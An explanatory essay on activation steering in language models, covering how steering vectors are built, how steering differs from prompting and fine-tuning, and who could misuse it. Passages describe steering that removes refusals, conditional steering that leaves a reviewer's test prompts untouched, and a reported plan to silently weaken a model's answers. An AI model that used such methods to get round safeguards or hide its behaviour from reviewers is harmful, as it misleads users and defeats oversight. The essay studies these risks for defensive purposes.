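# Misuse risks of activation steering, and the safety checks a steered model needs

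## What activation steering is

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal calculations. It leaves the prompt and the weights (the billions of numbers set by training) unchanged. Researchers have used steering to make answers shorter, warmer or less toxic, and to make a model refuse requests more often or less often. The same operation can produce both welcome and unwelcome changes. Once a deployer (whoever runs the model for users and answers for its behaviour) switches steering on, any earlier test results describe a different system.

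### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Braun (2026) describes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the model first looks up a list of numbers for each token. A stack of layers then transforms each list step by step, mixing in information from other tokens in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state. Much of the early work used Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

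Each layer adds its contribution to the list of numbers it receives, and engineers call this running total the residual stream. A change at one layer therefore carries into the layers above. It also affects later tokens, because they draw on the activations of earlier ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) uses this effect on later tokens to compare steering with adding words before a prompt.

Steering also depends on the empirical finding that many traits a person would name, such as positive sentiment or refusal, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. Moving an activation along a trait's direction strengthens that trait in the output. The idea that traits correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Braun separates a weak version (some traits work this way) from a strong one (nearly all do) and judges the strong version almost certainly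 false for current language models. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering needs only approximate linearity that is stable enough to act on. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which behaviours are linear enough to steer, and some behaviours that Braun studied respond to steering poorly or erratically.

### The operation

The basic form of steering is one addition:

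h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation of a token at a chosen layer. The steering vector v is a fixed direction with as many numbers as h. The steering strength α is a number that multiplies v before v is added to h. The result, h′, replaces h in the rest of the model's computation. A positive α should make the target behaviour more likely, and a negative α should make it less likely. Setting α to 0 gives the unsteered baseline.

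Steering strengths (α) can't be compared directly across papers, because a strength of 3 is a bigger push with a long vector than with a short one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scales every vector to length one, then multiplies it by a factor that evens out the differences in scale between layers. Other papers leave the vector at its original length. A deployer's record of α is therefore meaningful only if it also includes the exact vector, the layer and the scaling rule.

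A model with three-number activations is enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 3. Then

h′ = (2, −1, 0.5) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 2, 0.5).

Steering has changed only the second number. Suppose the model also represents another behaviour along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Researchers estimate how strongly an activation expresses a behaviour by taking the dot product of the activation and the behaviour's direction, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) uses the dot product for this purpose. Before steering, the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. Afterwards, it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. The reading for this second behaviour is now seven times as large, although the steering did not target it.

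The general rule follows from the formula:

u · h′ = u · h + α(u · v)

The unplanned shift is α times the overlap between the two directions, here 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. It is zero only if the directions are perpendicular, and Braun notes that the directions models learn are rarely exactly perpendicular. He cites a real case from Zou and colleagues in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse harmful requests less often.

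The same shift of 2.4 can have different effects on different tokens. A token that starts at −3 on the second behaviour ends at −0.6, while the token above ends at 2.8. If the behaviour shows in the text only when the reading passes 1, the shift visibly changes the output only in the second case. The toy example also stops at the layer where the addition happens. Later layers transform the shifted activation in ways a dot product does not capture, and overlap between directions predicts measured side effects poorly.

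### Where the vector comes from

Researchers were doing arithmetic on models' internal representations before chatbots. Word embeddings assign one list of numbers to each word, and calculating "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In image generators, researchers found directions that add a smile to a face. By 2022 researchers had also found steering vectors for language models, but each one required a separate optimisation run.

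Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a steering vector by subtraction instead of searching for one. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added that difference while the model continued some other text. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Even in these first experiments, steering made the text less fluent. On OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

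Zou and colleagues followed within months and gave the wider programme its name, representation engineering, with one half devoted to reading concepts from activations and the other to controlling them. Then Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper that later work often cites under the surname Rimsky, turned the single pair of prompts into an average over hundreds. Their construction, the difference of means, is now the standard one:

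v = (mean activation on examples with the behaviour) − (mean activation on examples without it)

The researchers built their examples from two-option questions. For example, a question testing for a preference for immediate rewards might offer ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week. They ran the model on each question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the other letter, and recorded the activation at that letter. Because the two texts differ in a single token, subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the texts share, such as topic and format. Averaging the differences over many questions reduces the remaining noise. The procedure needs no training, and producing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

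The choice of examples matters more than this recipe suggests. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention fixed and changed only the texts from which they collected activations and the positions at which they read them. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and counted a success when the output showed the target behaviour and was still readable. Vectors read at the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before the model has begun to answer, succeeded about 48 per cent of the time at their best settings. Vectors averaged over finished answers that clearly show the behaviour succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Two vectors with the same label, such as "concise", can therefore act quite differently, so the label can't replace testing the vector itself.

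Some methods train the vector on examples, much as one trains weights. Others take it from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into components that are easier to interpret. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found that trained interventions tend to achieve their effect with smaller side effects than vectors computed without training.

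### What the operator chooses

With a vector in hand, the operator still has four decisions to make.

The first choice is which layer to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 models and found that their vectors worked best in a narrow band a little before the middle. The middle is a common choice, but it isn't always the best one. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, an older and smaller model, towards talking about weddings, the effect peaked at the sixth layer and then declined. Operators generally choose a layer by testing several.

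The next choice is the steering strength, since too little has no visible effect and too much ruins the text. Panickssery and colleagues found that the quality of open-ended answers fell at larger strengths, according to both GPT-4's scores and human readers, so they capped the range.

The operator must also decide which token positions receive the vector, and papers differ on this. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt. Ong and colleagues steer both the prompt and the answer. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) adds it only at the final token position. These are different interventions even when v and α are identical, because steering the prompt changes how the model represents the user's request before it begins to reply.

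Steering can be always on or conditional. The plain formula pushes every activation the same way, whatever the input. Zou and colleagues describe a variant that checks which side of the direction an activation already lies on and pushes it further that way. Some of the newer methods Yang and colleagues tested include a gate, a small learned function that sets the steering strength for each token. Conditional steering is attractive because it can leave most conversations unchanged, but this also means that a reviewer whose test prompts never meet the condition will see only the model's ordinary behavior.

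### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Operators can already change a model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish steering from these methods by where each one acts. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
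| Prompting | The input text | Sending text to the model | The added text, in the prompt and in any log of it |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The weights, or a provider that trains on the customer's behalf | Weights that no longer match the original file |
| Steering | The activations, during the run | Reading and changing internal states | A small vector and the code that adds it |

Of the three methods, steering leaves the trace that is easiest to overlook. A vector for Llama 2 7B Chat is 4,096 numbers, or about eight kilobytes at two bytes a number. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) estimates that steering vectors take at least 5,000 times less storage than the weights of a post-trained model. The evidence is in the software that runs the model, so somebody who compares the weights on the server with the published ones will find no difference, and a log of prompts will look normal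 too. Steering is also easy to undo, because setting α to zero restores the original model, whereas undoing a fine-tune requires a copy of the old weights.

The boundary between steering and fine-tuning is less sharp than the table makes it look. Turner and colleagues call their vectors "virtual bias terms", a bias being a constant that a layer normally adds to its output. Zou and colleagues train small controllers that an operator can merge into the model, so that running them takes no extra computation. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) treats an activation change as a tightly restricted weight update. Once a change is merged, it shows up in a comparison of weights, and the operator can't switch it off without a copy of the original weights.

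It is doubtful that steering works better than a well-written prompt. The argument for steering is that its strength, α, can be adjusted continuously, unlike the wording of a prompt. In an early test on Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that adding a steering vector to a system prompt helped with corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to itself) but not with refusal. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 with neither, 0.79 with a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and 0.93 with both. For refusal, the prompt alone reached 0.95, and adding the vector lowered the figure to 0.92. In a broader comparison by Yang and colleagues on two Gemma 2 models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters, no steering method beat the main prompting baseline on the target behaviour without also causing more side effects overall. On this evidence, a deployer who can get the desired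 behaviour from a prompt has little reason to steer.

Steering differs from prompting more clearly in the access it requires than in how well it performs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets a person send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which also lets them see the weights, activations and gradients and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals. Steering needs only part of white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's internal states, and difference-of-means vectors can be computed without gradients. A customer who sends prompts to a hosted model cannot add a vector unless the provider builds in that option, but anyone who can run an open-weight model can. Published measurements therefore come almost entirely from fairly small open-weight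 models, which makes them an uncertain guide to the largest commercial ones.

A reviewer with only black-box access can notice that a model has started refusing harmless questions, but has no direct way to tell whether a hidden prompt, a fine-tune or a steering vector is responsible. To find out, the reviewer needs to inspect the running system and, preferably, run the same prompts again with any steering vector switched off.

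## How steering could be misused, and by whom

Researchers who publish steering methods often warn about misuse. Ye and colleagues warn that it could produce unwanted styles, refusals and incorrect outputs. *TopoSteer* (2026), a paper on choosing which layers to steer, adds that steering could bypass a model's safeguards. These warnings are predictions, not reports of harm to users.

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that attacks through steering generally require direct access to the running model. Ordinary customers don't have that access, but four kinds of people could get a harmful vector into the model: the operator of the service, an insider or intruder who can reach the software that runs the model for users, a supplier whose vectors or example texts other people use, and a deployer who causes harm by accident.

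### An operator who steers against the users

The operator already has all the access needed to steer the model, and has to hide the change only from users and outside reviewers. Its motive would usually be money or politics.

A company that runs a public-service assistant could steer it towards refusing users who write in a minority language that is expensive to support, or who ask how to file a complaint. These users would see a polite apology that looks just like the model's ordinary cautious refusals. Operators could also steer a shopping assistant towards praising their own brand, a companion app towards flattering users to keep them talking, or a financial assistant towards understating the fees on the products they sell.

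Users may well not notice this kind of misuse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. The 233 participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Two of the three advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. They raised the odds of preferring that option by roughly five to eight times, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. Even so, 86.8 and 78.9 per cent of participants called these two advisors helpful in the financial decisions, against 97.5 per cent for the neutral advisor. The study did not test steering vectors, but customers of a steered service would face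 the same difficulty, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the service gives honest advice.

### An insider or intruder

An insider or intruder can change the serving software but is not authorized to, and so must hide the change from the deployer as well as the users. An employee with a political grievance could make the model refuse questions about one party. A contractor paid by an advertiser could make it describe one brand slightly more warmly than others. An intruder working for a competitor could make the model introduce errors into the code it writes for one customer.

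In that last case, if the software applies the vector only to one customer's requests, everyone else gets normal service and the customer's complaint looks like ordinary model error. Researchers have begun to study attacks of this general kind. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) examines steering diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps, towards an attacker's chosen answer.

### A supplier of vectors or example texts

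Someone who supplies a steering vector needs no access to the service, because the deployer installs it. A vector advertised as producing a formal tone could also make the model refuse questions written in dialect. One sold for friendly customer service could make the model favour a sponsor's products, and one sold for confident answers could make it state falsehoods confidently. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that shared vectors and example texts can carry hidden effects.

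*TopoSteer* asks anyone who releases steering vectors to document their intended use, limitations and misuse risks. This documentation helps a deployer avoid an honest supplier's mistakes, but it offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, who can write a convincing description of a harmful vector.

Large numbers of people already download altered models from strangers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed the model's refusal direction so that it agrees to almost any task. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have had millions of downloads. These downloads show demand for ready-made changes in behaviour. However, the makers changed the models' weights, which suggests that a supplier who wants to reach many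 users would do better to offer a whole model than a steering vector.

### A well-meaning deployer

Accidental harm is probably the most likely of these cases, because it requires neither a motive nor secrecy. If a health information service steers its model to be more careful, the model might decline ordinary questions about doses. If the service tested only in English, it might not notice that the model declines more questions in other languages. A tutoring company that steers its model to be encouraging could end up with a tutor that praises wrong homework. A bank that steers its model to be brief could end up giving false answers because the model leaves out necessary qualifications.

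*AmbiSteer* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, warns that steering can lower the quality of answers or increase hallucination (fluent but false statements), whatever behaviour it targets. A deployer who measures only the target behaviour would miss these problems. The bank's answers would be shorter, and anyone reporting on the project would count that as a success.

### What has happened so far

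There are no confirmed cases of someone covertly using a steering vector on a public service. This is only weakly reassuring, because such steering would be hard to detect from outside. In the closest known case, the operator itself announced the possibility.

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5, with a system card describing its abilities and safety. Willison (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic had decided to limit the model's help with building frontier language models, such as designing training infrastructure or specialised chips, in a way users would not see. It listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small set of weights instead of all of them) among the methods. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per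 cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

A user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology instead moved the user to a less powerful model and displayed a notice. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and one policy expert called the plan "secret sabotage".

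Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to an older model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's reasons for the first design. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with few false alarms. Other operators, including some with worse aims, could find the same reasoning attractive.

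The case falls short of confirmed covert steering because Anthropic disclosed the policy, though deep in a 319-page document, and did not say there which of the listed methods it had applied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has since changed, and its changelog of 11 June notes that an earlier version described the initial safeguards. It is also debatable whether the plan was misuse. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model to develop frontier models, but that the first version of the policy was a serious mistake. The case does show that a leading developer considered steering vectors a workable way to weaken answers silently in a commercial product.

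An earlier incident caused the same kind of harm by a different method. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X, even when asked about something else, such as a baseball player's statistics. According to xAI's statement, reprinted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

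xAI said that the change had got round its code review for prompts, and it promised measures to stop employees from modifying the prompt in that way, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The remedy points to an insider, although the statement did not name anyone. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025).

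Whoever changed Grok did so through its prompt, which is a simpler tool than steering, and the result was so crude that users noticed almost at once. Users might have noticed a strong steering vector just as quickly, if it pulled unrelated conversations towards one subject. But an engineer investigating the change could not have found the vector by reading the system prompt, as they could an offending instruction. xAI later published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but publishing prompts would not reveal a steering vector.

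### Whether steering adds to the risk

The main argument that steering adds risk is that it is easy to conceal, since a steering vector appears in neither the prompt nor the weights. A user can't get the model to repeat a hidden instruction, because there is none. *TopoSteer* points out that an operator could also apply steering dynamically, which would let the serving software leave a reviewer's requests unsteered.

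Some evidence suggests that steering can also produce behaviour that prompting does not. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the two methods on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, with a judge model scoring each answer from 0 to 100. On a group of undesirable traits that included deception, manipulation and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), steering and prompting scored about the same, averaging 71.3 and 69.4. On hallucination, however, steering scored over 60 points higher. This may be because training makes models less likely to follow an instruction to invent facts, and a steering vector works without one.

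One opposing argument is that anyone who can add a vector to a running service can usually edit its system prompt too, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them. Both methods are more familiar than steering, and Anthropic's list treated all three as alternatives. Strong steering also makes the text worse. In Bas and Novak's experiment, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all the trials, and quality fell steadily as the steering got stronger, so an operator who chose the strength carefully could expect better text than the averages suggest.

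The opposing case is stronger for some actors than for others. Steering adds little to what an operator or malicious insider could make a model do, since a prompt would usually work as well. But it could make the damage harder to trace, because both alternatives leave more obvious evidence. The argument doesn't apply to well-meaning deployers, who aren't looking for the most effective way to do harm. Spoiled text also does little to prevent unwanted refusals, because a refusal can be a single stock sentence.

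### Whether reliable misuse is harder than it looks

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) conclude in the ethics statement of *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that reliable misuse of steering is "more constrained than commonly assumed". They infer this from an experiment on a different question, whether steered models could write useful training examples for safety classifiers (programs that flag harmful or unreliable text). Such classifiers need many examples of bad answers, which well-trained models rarely produce.

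The researchers steered OLMo-2, an open-weight model, towards four faults: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness (making claims that a supplied document contradicts or does not support). They replaced the bad answers in existing training sets with steered ones, trained a classifier on each new set and tested it on real examples. For comparison, they did the same with bad answers obtained by prompting. Steering led to a better classifier than prompting did in 41 of 136 steering set-ups (about 30 per cent). Unfaithfulness accounted for 31 of the 41, and toxicity for none. The researchers concluded that steering works well only in a narrow range of settings, where the answers show the fault, remain coherent and differ enough from one another.

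This result applies only partly to misuse, because a classifier learns from varied examples, while someone who wants to deny service to a language group can use the same refusal every time. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the set-ups that produced the fault most strongly tended to give worse classifiers, so a poor score in this experiment does not show that the steering failed to produce bad answers.

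Prompting was also hard to beat in some cases. On hallucination, only two of 28 steering set-ups beat it, but four more came within 0.002 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. That gap would hardly matter to someone who wanted false answers.

The share of set-ups that work understates a determined person's chances, because that person can try many and needs only one that works. The best set-up beat prompting on three of the four faults. Deshpande and colleagues accept that a motivated actor could use open-weight models to generate toxic or false text at scale, but argue that the actor would also have to evade deployed safety systems. That would hinder an outsider, but an operator controls the safety systems on its own service.

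Coherence generally fell as steering strength increased, and the answers usually became more alike, so strong steering has a fair chance of being noticed. The larger of the two models tested, with 32 billion parameters, was also harder to steer well. It did significantly better than the 7-billion-parameter model in only two of 16 comparisons and significantly worse in eight. If that pattern continued in much larger commercial models, steering them for misuse would be harder still, but two models from one family can't establish a trend.

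These limits mostly hinder people who don't test their settings, since a patient operator can search for a vector and strength that work. A narrow workable range is a hazard for well-meaning deployers, who could easily choose a setting outside it if they don't test.

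## What a controlled steering experiment does and does not show

Most published success rates for steering come from controlled diagnostics, experiments in which researchers steer a model under fixed conditions, with no users, to learn how it works. A deployer needs a deployment recipe, which specifies a vector, a layer, a strength, a rule for when to steer, and safeguards, all chosen for use with real people. Ye and colleagues, who studied where steering vectors should come from, describe their experiments as controlled diagnostics and not a deployment recipe. Their study is a useful test of that distinction because two of the behaviours they produced, blanket refusal and readable nonsense, are ones a malicious operator might want.

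### How the experiment worked

The researchers used three open-weight models that follow instructions: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They chose 20 targets, of which eleven were ordinary things for the model to mention, such as coffee or music, and seven were moods or styles, such as angry, flattering or full of emoji. The other two were refusing to answer and giving wrong or absurd answers in readable sentences.

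The steered models answered short general questions that did not name the target, such as "What supports creativity?" There were 100 questions for each thing or style, 80 for refusal and 70 for nonsense, for a total of 1,950 per model. These questions were separate from the texts used to build the vectors. A judge model scored the answers, and an answer that just repeated the word "cat" failed as unreadable.

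The researchers added the vector only while the model wrote its answer. For each source of activations, they tried several layers and strengths and kept the best score. They then averaged the scores over several standard ways of turning activations into a vector and over the four groups of targets, weighting each group equally. Refusal, a single behaviour with 80 questions, therefore counted as much as the whole group of 11 things.

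| Text that supplied the activations | Read at the last token | Averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The highest and lowest figures are the success rates of about 48 and 20 per cent given earlier. Because the researchers held everything else fixed, they can attribute the gap to the source, which is the kind of conclusion a controlled experiment can support. The gap appeared in all three models, from 0.336 against 0.119 in Llama to 0.586 against 0.281 in Gemma. The ranking differed slightly in Qwen, where averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better (0.527) than reading the last token of the prompt (0.506).

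Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to when the activations are read. Just before the answer begins, the activations reflect what the model is about to do, whereas afterwards they mostly reflect what it has already written. The researchers tested this on 16 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, in which the work is finished once the answer appears. A program could check these answers by matching text, without a judge model. Vectors read before the answer again steered far better than vectors that included it. The researchers also took vectors built from prompts and answers and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as a vector read just before the answer, which lowered success by 8 to 22 percentage points.

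Activations read just before an answer also contain irrelevant material, such as the topic of the last question and the chat format. The researchers removed much of it by running the same closing question without the request for the target behaviour and subtracting the resulting activations. For vectors built by averaging, this raised success a great deal:

| Model | No subtraction | Ordinary contrast examples subtracted | Matched context subtracted |
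|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

The models were the same in every column, so a low success rate may mean only that the vector was badly made. It is weak evidence that a model resists steering.

### Refusal and nonsense taken separately

The overall averages hide large differences between targets. Ye and colleagues report results for Gemma by target, and the figures here average those results over the five ways of building a vector. With activations from the last token of the prompt, the model refused 48 per cent of the questions when steered towards refusal and answered 58 per cent with readable nonsense when steered towards nonsense. With activations from the last token of the prompt and answer, it refused 4 per cent and answered 70 per cent with readable nonsense.

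For refusal, the last token of the answer alone worked about as well as the last token of the prompt (47 against 48 per cent), so the main finding about sources barely applies to refusal. Using 0.476 as the general chance of making a model misbehave would be wrong in nearly every particular case. The best individual results, 51 refusals out of 80 questions and 69 nonsensical answers out of 70, were also far above the averages.

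These rates are striking for such a simple operation, but the targets were artificial. One of the paper's examples of successful nonsense advises the user to "drink a cup of moonlight and wait for your shoes to teach you arithmetic", which nobody would act on. The experiment shows that steering can make an answer wrong while leaving its grammar intact. It did not measure whether the wrong answers were believable, which matters most if a steered model is giving out doses or bank charges.

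The refusal target has a similar limitation. The model was supposed to refuse everything, including a question about how to begin the day. Users would notice an assistant that refused more than half of all harmless questions. An operator who wanted to refuse only speakers of one language would need a condition that applied the vector only to their requests. The experiment had no such condition, so its refusal rate is weak evidence about whether targeted refusal would work.

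### What the score leaves out

The score depended only on whether an answer showed the target and was readable. A readable answer that mentioned coffee counted as a success even if its advice was bad. The researchers did not measure whether a model steered towards happiness also agreed with false statements, or whether one steered towards flattery became more willing to help with harmful requests. Their search for the best setting could therefore have chosen a layer and strength that seriously damaged the model's behaviour in ways the score did not measure.

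The questions were also easier than real use. They were short, general and unrelated, and the researchers report that they did not test long texts, conversations of several turns, multilingual use or larger models. A companion app might keep the same vector on through hundreds of messages, with each steered answer becoming part of the model's next input. A score from single questions can't show whether the effect then grows, fades or makes the conversation incoherent.

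Even the absolute success rates depend on the judge model. When Ye and colleagues rescored their outputs with a different judge, the weakest source's success rate rose from 0.12–0.28 to 0.59–0.69, though it still ranked last.

### Why the best score overstates a chosen setting

Testing every combination of candidate layers and strengths and keeping the best score makes sense for comparing what different vectors can achieve. But that score is a misleading forecast of how one setting will perform in use. Some settings really are better than others, and a deployer who copies one from another model may not get the best. The best score is also usually inflated by luck with the test questions.

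The effect of luck is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose an operator tries 50 settings that are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and tests each on 80 questions. Chance alone moves a setting's score up or down by about

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 percentage points. If the 50 scores are independent, the highest is on average about 2.25 times this amount above the true rate:

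0.50 + 2.25 × 0.056 ≈ 0.63.

The operator would report 63 per cent, but the same setting would score about 50 per cent on new questions. In practice the scores aren't independent, because every setting is tested on the same questions and similar steering strengths give similar results, so the reported score is usually inflated by less than this.

To check for this problem, Ye and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on five random splits of the questions, using one part of each split to choose the layers and strength and the other to measure success. The table shows the advantage of the last prompt token over averaged answers, with and without this precaution. The first column of figures is the difference between the best-of-grid averages.

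| Model | Gain with the best score on the grid | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.217 | 0.198 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.313 | 0.287 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.305 | 0.281 |

The gains shrank by only 8 or 9 per cent. A stronger source combined an instruction with worked examples. Its held-out gains were 0.253 for Llama, 0.320 for Gemma and 0.414 for Qwen. The uncertainty intervals for all six gains excluded zero. Lucky selection therefore does not explain the main finding.

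The check corrects less than it might seem to. These figures are differences between two success rates. Lucky selection had inflated both rates, so some of the inflation cancels out, and the individual rates could have fallen further than the gains did. The researchers also chose the settings separately for each target, using questions of the same kind as those in the final test. The result is a fair guide for someone who tunes a vector carefully and uses it on similar questions, but a poor one for someone who puts a single setting from a paper into a product. Ye and colleagues warn that their absolute numbers may overstate what such a setting would achieve.

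Other steering papers select their results in a similar way. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models towards seven types of question and reported the best score among settings that met a minimum for format and fluency. For Gemma, the search covered 34 combinations per type of question and the minimum was 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for Llama. The minimum keeps ruined text out of the results, but the reported setting is still the one that happened to score best.

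Finding a good setting need not require a full search. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes full searches as standard practice, but found that choosing settings on 50 to 100 examples gave comparable results for its own method. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) used a measure computed from the activations to pick promising layers in advance. For one way of building vectors, the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 89 per cent of the best layer's improvement with 5 steered runs. The top three layers achieved a median of 100 per cent with 15 runs, compared with 110 runs for the full search. The shortcut was less reliable for vectors from the last token. It also failed badly for one behaviour, survival instinct in Llama, where the top three layers fell 0.26 short of the best layer on a scale from 0 to 1.

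Because searching for a steering setting takes little compute, a deployer has little excuse for copying a published one without testing it. The same searches also help people who want to misuse a model. The gap between a best-of-grid score and the score of a preselected setting hardly hinders them, because they can run the search themselves.

### Whether published research can serve both purposes

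The vector, the code and the search procedure work the same way whatever the experimenter intended, so a critic can question the distinction between diagnostics and recipes. *Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) is a difficult case for that distinction. Guérand and Nguyen build vectors from the shape of the clouds that activations form, and they call their work a diagnostic and methodological study. They also print the full configuration of their main experiment so that others can reproduce it. In that experiment, the steered Llama model complied with harmful requests more often on all three of their automatic measures. The whole process, including the search, took about three hours and twenty minutes on one graphics processor.

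Other researchers need the published configuration to check whether the effect was genuine or came from a lucky setting, a serious concern in a field that routinely reports best scores. Guérand and Nguyen reran their chosen configuration with five new random seeds and found a small improvement each time in how well the vector separated harmful from harmless requests. Anyone verifying this result needs the configuration details, which a misuser would also want.

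Operators and insiders have the access that steering requires, and suppliers don't need it. The usual defence of such papers, that ordinary customers lack this access, doesn't address these groups.

Researchers can also argue that the relevant directions are already public. This argument is persuasive for refusal in common open-weight models, since thousands of models with the refusal direction removed are available to download. It is less persuasive when a paper makes steering work better or extends it to a new kind of model. For example, one new finding was that subtracting matched context almost tripled the success rate of one type of vector in Gemma.

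*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) extends steering to models that fill in a whole text over several passes. It adapts a refusal method that other researchers published in 2024 for ordinary language models. One diffusion model with 8 billion parameters refused 97 per cent of harmful requests when not attacked, and 96 per cent under an older attack that adds optimised text to the prompt. Steering reduced refusals to zero, as did another existing attack that doesn't use steering. However, a safety classifier rated 57 per cent of that attack's outputs as safe, compared with 16 per cent of the steered outputs.

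The study exposed a weakness that earlier methods had only partly revealed. Developers of diffusion models needed to know about it, but attackers would also benefit from knowing. When Shnaidman and colleagues applied the steering vector to Llama 3, an ordinary language model, it had no measurable effect. Someone with a different type of model would have to build a new vector, but could follow the same procedure.

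A controlled steering experiment is a diagnostic rather than a recipe, and nobody should install a vector because it scored well in an experiment that ignored other behaviours. But calling the experiment diagnostic doesn't stop others from using its methods, so the case for publishing has to rest on whether the knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. The work of Ye and colleagues probably helps defenders more, because it shows deployers how much a vector's origin matters, and operators who only want a model to refuse can already get that with a prompt.

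### How researchers describe the risks

Most of these papers include a short statement that the same technique can help or harm, but their recommendations for dealing with misuse differ.

| Paper | Misuse it mentions | Precautions it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Unwanted styles, refusals and incorrect outputs | Safety checks for the specific task, and tests for unintended changes |
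| Guérand and Nguyen | Weakened safeguards, and changes that are hard to detect from the text | Several judges, robustness checks and open reporting of failures |
| Shnaidman and colleagues | Bypassing a model's safety training | Access controls, monitoring and broad validation |
| Morise | Applying a safety vector in the opposite direction | Safeguards that process the output |

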